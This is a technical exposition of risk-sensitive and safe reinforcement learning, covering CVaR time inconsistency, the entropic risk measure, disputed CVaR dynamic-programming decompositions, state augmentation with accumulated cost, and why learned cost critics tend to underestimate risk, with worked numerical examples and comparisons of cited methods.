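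### How CVaR reverses a choice

If a fair coin lands tails, the decision-maker incurs a cost of 10. If it lands heads, the decision-maker chooses between a sure cost of 11.5 and a gamble with equal chances of costing 0 or 12. The table compares the two choices by expected cost and by CVaR at 50%, the average cost over the worst half of outcomes.

| | Gamble | Sure cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, from the start | 8 | 10.75 |
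| Expected cost, after heads | 6 | 11.5 |
| Average of the worst half, from the start | 11 | 11.5 |
| Average of the worst half, after heads | 12 | 11.5 |

The gamble has the lower expected cost both at the start and after heads. Its CVaR is lower at the start but higher after heads.

With the gamble, a quarter of all runs cost 12, a quarter cost 0 and half cost 10. The worst half consists of the runs that cost 12 and an equal number that cost 10, so it averages 11. After heads, only the runs that cost 12 or 0 remain, and the worst half of these all cost 12. With the sure cost, the worst half contains only heads runs, which each cost 11.5, so it averages 11.5 both before the toss and after heads.

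This is called time inconsistency. A decision-maker who plans to gamble after heads switches to the sure cost once heads comes up, even though the plan already allowed for that result. Dynamic programming fails for the same reason. It works backward, so it first selects the sure cost after heads, and it therefore finds a policy with a CVaR of 11.5 from the start instead of the one with a CVaR of 11.

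### Which statistics can be computed backward

Working backward can fail for choosing actions but still succeed for evaluating a policy that is already fixed. The variance is an example. Without discounting, if the cost of the current step is a known $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(c+C_{t+1})^2]=c^2+2c\,\mathbb{E}[C_{t+1}]+\mathbb{E}[C_{t+1}^2],$$

so one can compute the mean and the mean square together, step by step, and obtain the variance from them. The mean square alone would not be enough, because the formula also needs the mean.

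Mark Rowland and colleagues generalised this in 2019. They call a finite set of statistics Bellman closed if, in any MDP, one can compute their values at each step from that step's cost and their values at the next step. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, restate the result for undiscounted problems. Among averages of functions of the total cost $C$, the only Bellman-closed sets consist of averages of $C^\ell e^{\lambda C}$, for a fixed $\lambda$ and powers $\ell$ from 0 up to some limit. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the mean, mean square and higher moments. CVaR and the quantiles are not known to belong to any Bellman-closed set.

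Distributional reinforcement learning can still approximate tail measures by storing an approximate distribution of future cost for each state. Marthe and colleagues bound the error when the approximation consists of $N$ equally weighted points. For CVaR over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, the error is at most $H^2\Delta/(2N\alpha)$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\Delta$ is the range of the cost at one step. They tested this with 1,000 points on a chain of 70 steps, each of which added 0 or 1 to the total with equal probability. The error grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but stayed well below the bound. The bound is loose here, since for $\alpha=0.1$ it is 24.5 on a total between 0 and 70.

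Marthe and colleagues prove that working backward from the last step is guaranteed to find the best policy only for the mean, its exponential generalisation, and measures that rank outcomes the same way as either of these. This limit holds even when the exact distribution of cumulative cost is known at every state. The theorem covers undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps, and measures that change little when the distribution changes little.

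Their proof uses two properties that a measure must have. One is independence, which means that mixing two cost distributions with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. CVaR violates independence in the coin example, where the third distribution is the cost of 10 after tails. Quantiles, including VaR, also violate it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any continuous measure that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the average of some function of the total cost.

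A risk measure has the translation property if adding the same amount to every cost never reverses its ranking of two options. CVaR has this property, but the average squared cost does not. A sure cost of 3 has a lower average square than an even gamble between 0 and 5 (9 against 12.5). If the run has already cost 10, the gamble has the lower average square (162.5 against 169). The best action therefore depends on the cost so far, which the state does not include. Among measures that average a continuous function of the total cost, only those with a linear or exponential function have the translation property.

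### The exponential measure

For costs, the exponential measure, often called the entropic risk measure, is

$$U_\lambda(C)=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda C}\big],\qquad\lambda>0.$$

The entropic risk measure approaches the expected cost as $\lambda$ falls to 0 and the highest possible cost as $\lambda$ grows. For normally distributed costs with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $m+\lambda\sigma^2/2$.

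It allows working backward because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the run has already cost $b$, then $e^{\lambda(b+C)}=e^{\lambda b}e^{\lambda C}$, so the past multiplies every option by the same positive number and cannot change which is best. Ronald Howard and James Matheson gave the corresponding recursion in 1972. In terms of costs, it is

$$V_\lambda(s)=\min_a\Big(c(s,a)+\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda V_\lambda(s')}\Big),$$

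if the cost of a step is fixed by the state and action. In the coin example, the gamble is better when $\lambda$ is below about 1.39 and the sure cost is better when it is above. In both cases the ranking is the same before and after the toss.

When the total cost is either 0 or 1, the exponential measure ranks the robot's corridors exactly as expected cost does. If the probability of a crash is $\rho$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda C}]=1+\rho(e^\lambda-1)$, which rises with $\rho$ for every $\lambda>0$. The measure can change the ranking only when total costs take more than two values.

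Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a model-free algorithm for the undiscounted case. It adapts Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the cost from each state and action onward and corrects it after every observed transition. With $\delta=c+\min_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$ for the error in the current estimate, and a step size $\eta$, the two updates are

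$$\text{ordinary: } Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\,\delta,\qquad\text{exponential: } Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\,(e^{\lambda\delta}-1).$$

An unexpectedly high cost therefore raises the estimate by more than an equally large saving lowers it. The estimate settles where $e^{\lambda\delta}$ averages 1, a condition equivalent to the exponential recursion. Su and colleagues prove convergence if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the errors stay within preset bounds.

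The bounds are necessary because the exponential measure can be infinite even when the expected cost is finite. Suppose a run has a 90% chance of continuing at each step and every continuation costs 1, so the expected cost is 9. Each extra step multiplies the probability of a run of that length by 0.9 and multiplies $e^{\lambda C}$ by $e^\lambda$, so the expected value of $e^{\lambda C}$ is infinite once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.105.

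The same algorithm can also minimise the entropic value at risk (EVaR), an upper bound on CVaR:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda C}]}{\alpha}.$$

One finds the best policy for each of many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the lowest result. On two small problems, the learned EVaR matched the value from an exact method after about 20,000 samples. Another reported result is inconsistent. In simulations of one problem, the policy learned for the worst 20% always had a positive total reward, while the policy learned for the worst 60% averaged $-0.074$. The 20% policy is therefore better at the 60% level too, so the 60% policy cannot be optimal. EVaR can also lead to a different decision from CVaR. At the 50% level in the coin example, EVaR is about 11.55 for the gamble and 11.5 for the sure cost, so the sure cost is better from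 the start.

Discounting disrupts the exponential recursion. Because $e^{\lambda(c+\gamma C)}=e^{\lambda c}e^{\lambda\gamma C}$, the remaining cost has the parameter $\lambda\gamma$ instead of $\lambda$. Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 how to work backward with a different parameter at every step, but the best action then depends on the time as well as the state.

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid this with a recursion that Evan Porteus studied in 1975, which keeps the parameter constant. In terms of costs, a policy's value $X$ satisfies

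$$X(s,a)=e^{\lambda c(s,a)}\sum_{s',a'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,X(s',a')^\gamma.$$

They give two model-free algorithms for the optimal version and prove that both converge. They also state that $X$ is the expected exponential of the discounted total cost, but this is false in general. Take $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and suppose that a run costs nothing for two steps and that a coin toss just before the third decides whether that step costs 4 or 0. The discounted total is then 1 or 0, so the expected exponential is $(e+1)/2$, about 1.86, whereas the recursion gives $\sqrt{(e^2+1)/2}$, about 2.05. The algorithms therefore optimise Porteus's recursive criterion, which may be a reasonable measure of risk but differs from the expected exponential of the discounted total cost.

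Their example shows how strongly such a criterion can weight a rare loss. One action gains 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that loses 10 at every later step, for a discounted total of 100 with a discount factor of 0.9. The alternative is to do nothing. The discounted expected loss from that 1% chance is 0.9, so acting is slightly better on average. With their risk parameter set to 0.1, the same chance counts as much as a certain loss of about 48.6, so doing nothing is far better. A designer with no strong view about the parameter could easily choose a value that makes the policy avoid nearly every risk.

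### The dispute over a recursion for CVaR

Researchers also tried to work backward with CVaR itself by adding a risk level to the state. The idea comes from a decomposition by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. The worst share $\alpha$ of all runs contains some share $y_{s'}$ of the runs through each next state $s'$, and these shares average $\alpha$ when weighted by the probability of each state. For a fixed policy, CVaR is the highest value that any such division gives:

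$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{y}\sum_{s'}\frac{P(s')\,y_{s'}}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y_{s'}}(s'),\qquad\sum_{s'}P(s')\,y_{s'}=\alpha.$$

This form leaves out the cost of the current step, which one can add to the later costs. In the coin example, let the worst half of all runs include a share $y$ of the heads runs and $1-y$ of the tails runs. The sum is then $y\,\mathrm{CVaR}_y(\text{heads})+10(1-y)$. Maximizing it over $y$ gives the correct values, 11 with the gamble (at $y=0.5$) and 11.5 with the sure cost (at $y=1$).

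In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed using this decomposition to choose actions as well. Their algorithm finds the best action for each state and each risk level $y$, and then maximises over $y$. Since $y$ lies between 0 and 1, a modest grid of values is enough to cover it. Several later papers built on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can give a wrong value and a suboptimal policy however fine the grid. The same error occurs in the coin example. After heads, the sure cost is better when $y$ is below about 0.52, and the gamble is better when $y$ is above it. Taking the better action at each level and then maximising over $y$ gives 10.78, but the lowest CVaR any policy can achieve is 11.

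The error comes from exchanging a minimum and a maximum. The correct calculation fixes a policy, finds the worst half of its runs, and then compares policies. In the recursion of Chow and colleagues, the action can change with each candidate for the worst half, which makes the result too low. Hau and colleagues give a counterexample, restated here in costs by subtracting each reward from 100. A run is equally likely to start in either of two states. One state costs 90. In the other, the choice is between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. At the 50% level, the recursion gives 96. The best policy takes the sure cost and has a CVaR of 100, while the gamble has a CVaR of 114. The two actions tie at the risk level where the recursion reaches its maximum, so the recursion gives no reason to prefer the better one.

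Hau and colleagues also confirm that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. A similar recursion does find the best policy for VaR. The VaR of a cost is a minimum over possible divisions of the tail, and this minimum can be swapped with the minimum over policies without changing the result. This is consistent with the theorem of Marthe and colleagues because the recursion adds the risk level to the original state.

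*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to the evaluation of policies that do depend on the risk level. Suppose the policy in the coin example takes the sure cost when $y$ is at most 0.52 and gambles when it is higher. The recursion assigns this policy a CVaR of 10.78 and a risk level of 0.52 after heads, so the policy takes the sure cost. But the worst half of its runs is then all the heads runs, so the risk level after heads should be 1, and at that level the policy would gamble. No risk level after heads is consistent with both the policy's action and the tail that the action produces. The paper proves that the recursion evaluates such a policy correctly exactly when a consistent assignment of risk levels exists, and otherwise makes the policy look better than it is.

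The method was attractive partly because a single policy, started at different risk levels, was supposed to be optimal for all of them. Godbout and Durand give an MDP in which this is impossible. From starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best policies all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

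### Why a new cost function is not enough

A designer who keeps the ordinary Bellman equation can't always make the policy cautious by changing the cost function. Suppose the aim is to minimise the average square of the number of scrapes in a run. One scrape should then count 1 and two should count 4, so the first scrape has to cost 1 and the second 3. No cost function can make that distinction if the state doesn't record whether the robot has already scraped the wall.

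Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If two reward functions on the same states and actions rank all possible state-action sequences in the same order, then the total reward under one is a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. The same is true of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. So no reward function can reproduce the usual risk-averse functions of the total, including the quadratic and exponential ones. The exponential recursion is consistent with this because it combines costs by multiplication and a logarithm instead of adding them.

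The theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which most applications satisfy. More importantly, it counts every conceivable sequence, even those that cannot happen in a given environment. If the states form a tree, so that each can be reached in only one way, the state determines the total so far, and a suitable reward function exists. Skalse and Abate reply that finding this function requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would no longer work in another one. They also note that a designer who already knows the desired policy can always write a reward that makes it optimal, if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. But the designer generally cannot make the reward rank all the other policies correctly, which matters because a learner rarely finds the exact optimum.

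### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

The tree suggests a general solution, which is to record the cost so far in the state. Let the new state be $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the total cost up to that point, and suppose there is no discounting. If the only charge is 1 at the end of any run with $b>z$, the expected sum of charges is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C>z\}\big]=\Pr(C>z).$$

The probability of a high total is now an expected cumulative cost, so the Bellman equation applies to it and it is linear in the occupancy measure of the larger states. One can minimise VaR by searching for the smallest $z$ at which some policy keeps this probability within the chosen share of runs.

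CVaR needs one more step. In 2000 R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that expresses it as a minimum over a threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big(z+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big]\Big),$$

where $(C-z)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $z$, or 0 if it does not. Raising $z$ slightly increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $\Pr(C>z)/\alpha$ times as much. The two effects balance when a share $\alpha$ of runs exceeds $z$, that is, at the VaR. The formula then adds the average excess of those runs to $z$, which gives their average cost.

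For a given $z$, the expected excess is also an ordinary expected cost on the larger state, with a single charge of $(b-z)_+$ at the end of the run. One can thus find the policy with the lowest CVaR by solving one such problem for each threshold:

$$\min_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_z\Big(z+\frac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-z)_+\big]\Big).$$

The two operations can be exchanged here because both are minimisations. Hau and colleagues point out that their counterexample therefore does not affect this method. The table shows the search in the coin example at the 50% level.

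| Threshold $z$ | Expected excess, gamble | Expected excess, sure cost | $z$ plus twice the smaller excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 11.5 |
| 11.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The lowest value is 11, at $z=10$, where the gamble is better. If the threshold stays at 10 after heads, the decision-maker has no reason to change the plan, since the expected excess is then 1 for the gamble and 1.5 for the sure cost. The choice reverses only if the decision-maker recalculates the worst half after the toss. A search over $z$ that follows the local slope could stop between $z=11$ and $z=11.5$, where the last column stays at 11.5, and return the sure cost.

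The larger state requires a lot of computation. If a robot can scrape the wall at each of 1,000 steps, there can be up to 1,001 totals for every original state. Discounting makes this much worse, because the total then depends on when the scrapes happened as well as how many there were. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run of 20 steps has $2^{20}$ possible totals, more than a million, compared with 21 without discounting. If costs vary continuously, so does the total, and the algorithm has to approximate it. Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

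Godbout and Durand mention two further drawbacks of this approach: the total has no upper limit, and the method finds a policy for only one risk level at a time. Both can be mitigated. When costs cannot be negative, the total needs tracking only until it passes $z$. After that, every unit of cost adds exactly one unit of excess, so the rest of the run is an ordinary expected-cost problem. If the state records how much of the threshold is left instead of how much the run has cost, a single solution covers every starting threshold, and the risk level $\alpha$ affects only the final search over $z$.

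A model-free learner must also observe what happens from each combination of state and total. High totals are rare under a reasonably safe policy, so the learner has the least data about the combinations that determine the tail.

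## Estimating expected cost from a policy's own runs

Averaging the total cost over many runs of a policy gives an unbiased estimate of its expected cost. To improve the policy, a learner also has to know which states and actions lead to the cost, so it usually trains a cost critic to estimate the expected cost from each state or state-action pair. But cost critics often underestimate this cost, and much recent work tries to correct the bias.

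### Averages over complete runs

Under a fixed policy, the total cost of every run has expectation $J_c(\pi)$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_c]=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb{E}[C(\tau_n)]=J_c(\pi).$$

This holds for any number of runs and any process, Markov or not, as long as the observer sets the number of runs in advance. If the observer instead stops at the robot's first crash and estimates the risk as one divided by the number of trips, the estimate for the short corridor averages 0.155, more than three times the true risk of 0.049.

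If the runs are independent, the typical distance between the average and the true value is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the total cost across runs. For an indicator cost with probability $\rho$, $\sigma_C=\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. After 1,000 trips the standard error is 0.007 in the short corridor and 0.004 in the long one, and the difference in risk between them, 0.029, is about 3.6 times its own standard error. With 100 trips in each corridor, the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so the observer could easily rank the corridors wrongly.

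The average cost over a policy's runs is a much less precise estimate of its expected cost when costs cluster in a few runs. One policy from the earlier comparison commits 25 violations in every run, so a single run is enough to measure its expected cost. The other commits 1,000 violations in one run out of 40, and after 100 runs its average still has a standard error of about 16 violations.

In practice the observer has to estimate $\sigma_C$ from the same runs, which can go badly wrong for rare events. There is a 13.5% chance that 100 trips down the long corridor include no crash. The estimated risk and the estimated standard error are then both zero. (Very small probabilities need far more runs.)

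### Learning a cost critic

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes safe learning with two critics, one for reward and one for cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage of an action as

$$A_C(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s),$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the policy's expected cost from state $s$ and $Q_C(s,a)$ is its expected cost if it first takes action $a$. If the robot tosses a coin at the start, its risk there is 0.034. The short corridor then has an advantage of $+0.015$ and the long one $-0.015$. The learner should make actions with a positive cost advantage less likely.

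One way to train the critic is to wait until the run ends and move each estimate toward the cost $C_t$ that followed:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big(C_t-V(s_t)\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. With $\alpha=1/n$ at the $n$th visit to a state, this is the plain average of the costs that followed each visit. The alternative is temporal-difference learning, which replaces most of the observed cost with the critic's own estimate for the next state:

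$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\big(c_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big).$$

At the correct values, the average change is zero in every state, because the Bellman equation holds there.

Suppose three states in a row always lead to a crash, which incurs a cost of 1 on leaving the third state. The estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting. After one run, the average-based update gives an estimate of 0.1 for all three states. After an identical second run, it gives $0.1+0.1\times(1-0.1)=0.19$ for each.

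With the one-step update, only the third state's estimate changes in the first run, from 0 to 0.1, because the other two states lead to states whose estimates are still 0. In the second run, the second state's estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 0.1, to 0.01, and the third's rises to 0.19. The first state's estimate is still 0. It takes 27 runs to pass 0.5, compared with 7 for the average-based update.

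Other methods lie between these two. An $n$-step target adds the next $n$ observed costs to the critic's estimate for the state reached. TD($\lambda$), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, averages these targets over all $n$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. At $\lambda=0$ it is the one-step update, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses the whole run. The table gives the estimates after two runs if the learner updates at the end of each run.

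| Update | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Two steps | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| TD($\lambda$), $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Whole run | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The one-step update is slow here, but it can make better use of data when many runs pass through the same states. Suppose a side door also leads to the entrance of the short corridor. The robot has used the door ten times without a crash (a 60% chance) and has made thousands of trips from its usual start. Averaging the ten runs gives an estimated risk of 0 from the door. The one-step update moves the door's estimate toward the estimate for the corridor entrance, which is close to the correct 0.049 because of the thousands of other trips. A one-step target also varies less, because it depends on the chance events of one step rather than the whole run, and the learner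 can use it before the run ends.

These benefits depend on the state containing enough information. If it leaves out how loose the robot's wheels are, for example, one-step estimates stay wrong no matter how many trips the robot makes, but whole-run averages do not. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ reduce this error without removing it.

Geibel and Wysotzki use a one-step update for the risk of each action. After a transition from $x$ to $x'$ under action $u$, it is

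$$\bar Q(x,u)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u)+\alpha\,\big(\bar r+\bar\gamma\,\bar Q(x',u^*)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the cost, $\bar\gamma$ is its discount factor and $u^*$ is the action with the best weighted sum of value and risk in $x'$. Since $u^*$ need not be the safest action, $\bar Q$ follows the risk of the policy that the learner currently prefers, and not the lowest risk that any policy could achieve.

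### When the estimates converge

If the critic is a table with one entry for each state and action, there are proofs that its estimates converge to the correct values. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, list the usual conditions for an algorithm of this kind. The MDP must be finite, the discount factor must be below 1, the costs must have finite variance, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must satisfy

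$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the estimates can move any distance from a bad start, and the second ensures that random fluctuations die out. A rate of $1/n$ meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, so the average-based estimate of the short corridor's risk would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.05, as large as the risk itself.

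For undiscounted risk, Geibel and Wysotzki also require either that every policy eventually ends the run, or that at least one does and every policy that does not end it has infinite cost. An indicator cost alone cannot meet the second condition, because a robot that circles a lobby forever without crashing has a cost of 0. The one-step update also cannot correct the estimates for the states in such a loop. If they all start at 0.5, every target is 0.5 and the estimates never change.

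When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network can store the estimates instead. An update for one state then changes the estimates for others. This lets the learner estimate the risk of states it has not visited, but many harmless steps near a hazard can also lower the estimate at the hazard. Geibel and Wysotzki state that neither ordinary Q-learning nor their own algorithm is guaranteed to converge in general when a neural network is used, but their tank controllers still worked well in tests.

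Without a guarantee, the natural check is to compare the critic's estimates with average costs over complete runs. Gao and colleagues did this with 1,000 runs of the current policy at a time. The check is unbiased, but their runs last up to 1,000 steps and training takes 10 million, so a single check can use a tenth as many steps as all of training.

### Why cost critics tend to be too low

Costs are usually rarer than rewards. A robot may receive some reward for progress at every step, but in the short corridor only 1% of steps end in a crash. A network that predicts an immediate cost of 0 at every step has a mean squared error of 0.0100, and one that predicts the correct 1% has an error of 0.0099. Learning the correct risk therefore barely reduces the error that training minimises. One-step targets make the problem worse at first, because each target is usually a cost of zero plus an estimate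 that is still near zero.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of how a policy trained on learned predictions of reward and cost can remain unsafe. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. If the training data contain no example of the unsafe event, the predicted cost is 0 for both actions and the policy chooses the unsafe one. The algorithm measures the real cost and keeps raising the weight on predicted cost, but the weighted cost remains 0, so the policy doesn't change. The same would happen with a cost critic that gave both actions the same estimate.

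Errors in the two critics also have different consequences. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which deals with learning from a fixed dataset, argues that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas underestimated costs can make the policy unsafe. The level of a cost estimate matters because it is compared with a limit, so subtracting 0.02 from every cost estimate could make a forbidden corridor acceptable. The claim about rewards is too strong for algorithms that weigh reward against cost, where the size of reward differences also matters, but even there, adding 10 to every reward estimate would change nothing.

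Even a critic with errors that average zero produces estimates that are too low once a learner selects the action with the lowest one. Gao and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_C(s',a')+\epsilon\big)\Big]\le\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a'),$$

with $\epsilon$ the error in each estimate. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.05, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.07, independently of the other. The lower of the two estimates is 0.03 three times out of four, so it averages 0.04. An update that uses this minimum as its target passes the error back to earlier states, where further minimisation can add to it.

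Selecting actions by their estimated values also makes reward critics overestimate, because the learner looks for the highest reward. In both cases, trying the action tends to correct the error, but each correction to a cost critic requires the learner to do something more dangerous than it expected. Overestimated costs are less likely to be corrected, because the policy avoids actions it believes are costly.

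Gao and colleagues measured the critic's error in two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PID Lagrangian. In both, the critic's estimates stayed well below the 1,000-run averages during training, across several simulated tasks. They attribute this to policy updates that favour actions with low estimated costs. Slow learning may explain part of the gap, since a critic that starts near zero also underestimates cost until its updates have carried later costs back to earlier states, as in the three-state example.

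### Raising the estimates

A common remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate, as *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) does for automated driving. In the two-action example, the maximum of two independent estimates averages 0.06 for each action. If the learner then picks the action with the lower maximum, the estimate for the chosen action averages 0.0525, close to the true value of 0.05.

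*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and uses the higher estimate from two drawn at random for each target. It draws with replacement, so a quarter of the time both draws are the same critic and the target isn't raised. *Don't Trade Off Safety* takes the mean of several critics' estimates and adds a multiple of their standard deviation. All of these methods raise an estimate only where the critics' estimates differ. If the training data contains no crashes, the critics may all estimate a cost of zero, which these methods would leave unchanged.

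Another option is to start with high risk estimates. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, propose a critic that estimates the probability that a run stays within its cost allowance, and suggest initialising it so that every state counts as unsafe until shown otherwise. If the risk estimates are stored in a table, start at 1 and are updated from whole runs with a learning rate of 0.1, a state needs 34 harmless visits before its estimate falls below 3%. The protection is weaker with a neural network, because harmless visits to other states can lower the estimate for a state the learner has never visited.

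Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the upward bias into training. Their critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure from an indicator cost. It minimises

$$k\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_C]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_C]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[(Q_C-\text{target})^2\Big],$$

where the target is the one-step target and $k$ sets the strength of the bias. The first expectation is over recorded actions and the second over actions that the current policy would take in the same states. For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

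$$Q_C(s,a)=\text{target}+k\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

with $\beta$ the share of each action in the data. If half of the recorded trips use each corridor and the policy now takes the short one 80% of the time, this raises the short corridor's estimate by $0.6k$ and lowers the long one's by $0.6k$. Weighted by the policy's own choices, the average goes up by $0.36k$. The estimates are thus conservative for the policy as a whole, but not for each action. When all the data come from the current policy, the bias disappears.

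The critic also screens actions while the robot explores. The policy proposes up to 100 actions, and the robot takes the first whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the permitted failure probability and the failure rate in the previous round of training. If the permitted probability is 3%, the discount factor is 0.99 and the previous round had no failures, the threshold is 0.0003, so small errors in the critic's estimates can decide which actions pass.

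Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that has to walk without falling. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better task performance.

They also prove that after each policy update, with high probability, the chance of failure exceeds the limit by at most

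$$\frac{\gamma\,m\sqrt{2d}}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}+e.$$

Here $m$ is the largest average cost advantage in any state, $d$ is the permitted change in the policy, $b$ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage, and $e$ is the sampling error. Overestimation lowers the bound, but the first term can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $d=0.0001$ and $m=0.01$, the first term is 1.4, which is greater than any probability. To cancel it, $b$ would have to be about 0.014.

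In the experiments, failures continued even with a limit of 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network's large errors early in training. A learner that starts without data would have to fail a few times even without these errors. With higher limits, the failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 runs.

Researchers disagree about whether underestimation is the main danger. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a penalty to its critic's training to prevent overestimates of future risk. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for learning from fixed datasets, raises risk estimates only for actions that are unsafe or unlike those in the data.

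### Weighting caution by uncertainty

An upward bias can also make a critic less useful for improving the policy. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, many algorithms change the action in the direction in which the estimated cost falls fastest, so the slope of the estimates matters as well as their level. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics often inflate or flatten the estimates, which weakens this signal. If one steering angle has a true risk of 2% and another 20%, but the critic estimates 60% and 62%, the policy's updates will only weakly favor the safer angle.

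Their uncertainty-weighted critic is meant to be cautious mainly where it has little data and predicts a high cost. Let $g$ be the gradient of the critic's estimate for a state and action with respect to the network's parameters. The uncertainty of that estimate is

$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g,$$

where the sum runs over a batch of recorded steps and $\delta$ is a small constant. For a table this would be $1/(n+\delta)$, with $n$ the number of times the state and action occur in the batch. A conservative term in the training loss has weight $\log(1+u)$, doubled where the predicted cost is above the batch average. A hazard that the critic wrongly predicts to be cheap doesn't get the doubled weight.

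The conservative term may be misprinted. As printed, minimising it raises the estimated cost of the recorded action and lowers that of randomly drawn alternatives, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise the estimates for actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data. If the printed form is intended, it biases the critic's cost estimates downward for actions absent from the data.

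After each update, a refinement step moves the most uncertain estimates toward values interpolated from similar states and actions whose estimates have low uncertainty. This should smooth out noise, but it could also hide a small hazard surrounded by safe states.

Bethell and colleagues compared three critics within the same learning algorithm on six simulated tasks. The table gives mean cost, with mean reward in brackets.

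| Task and cost limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2, 5.0 | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach, 5.0 | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
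| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

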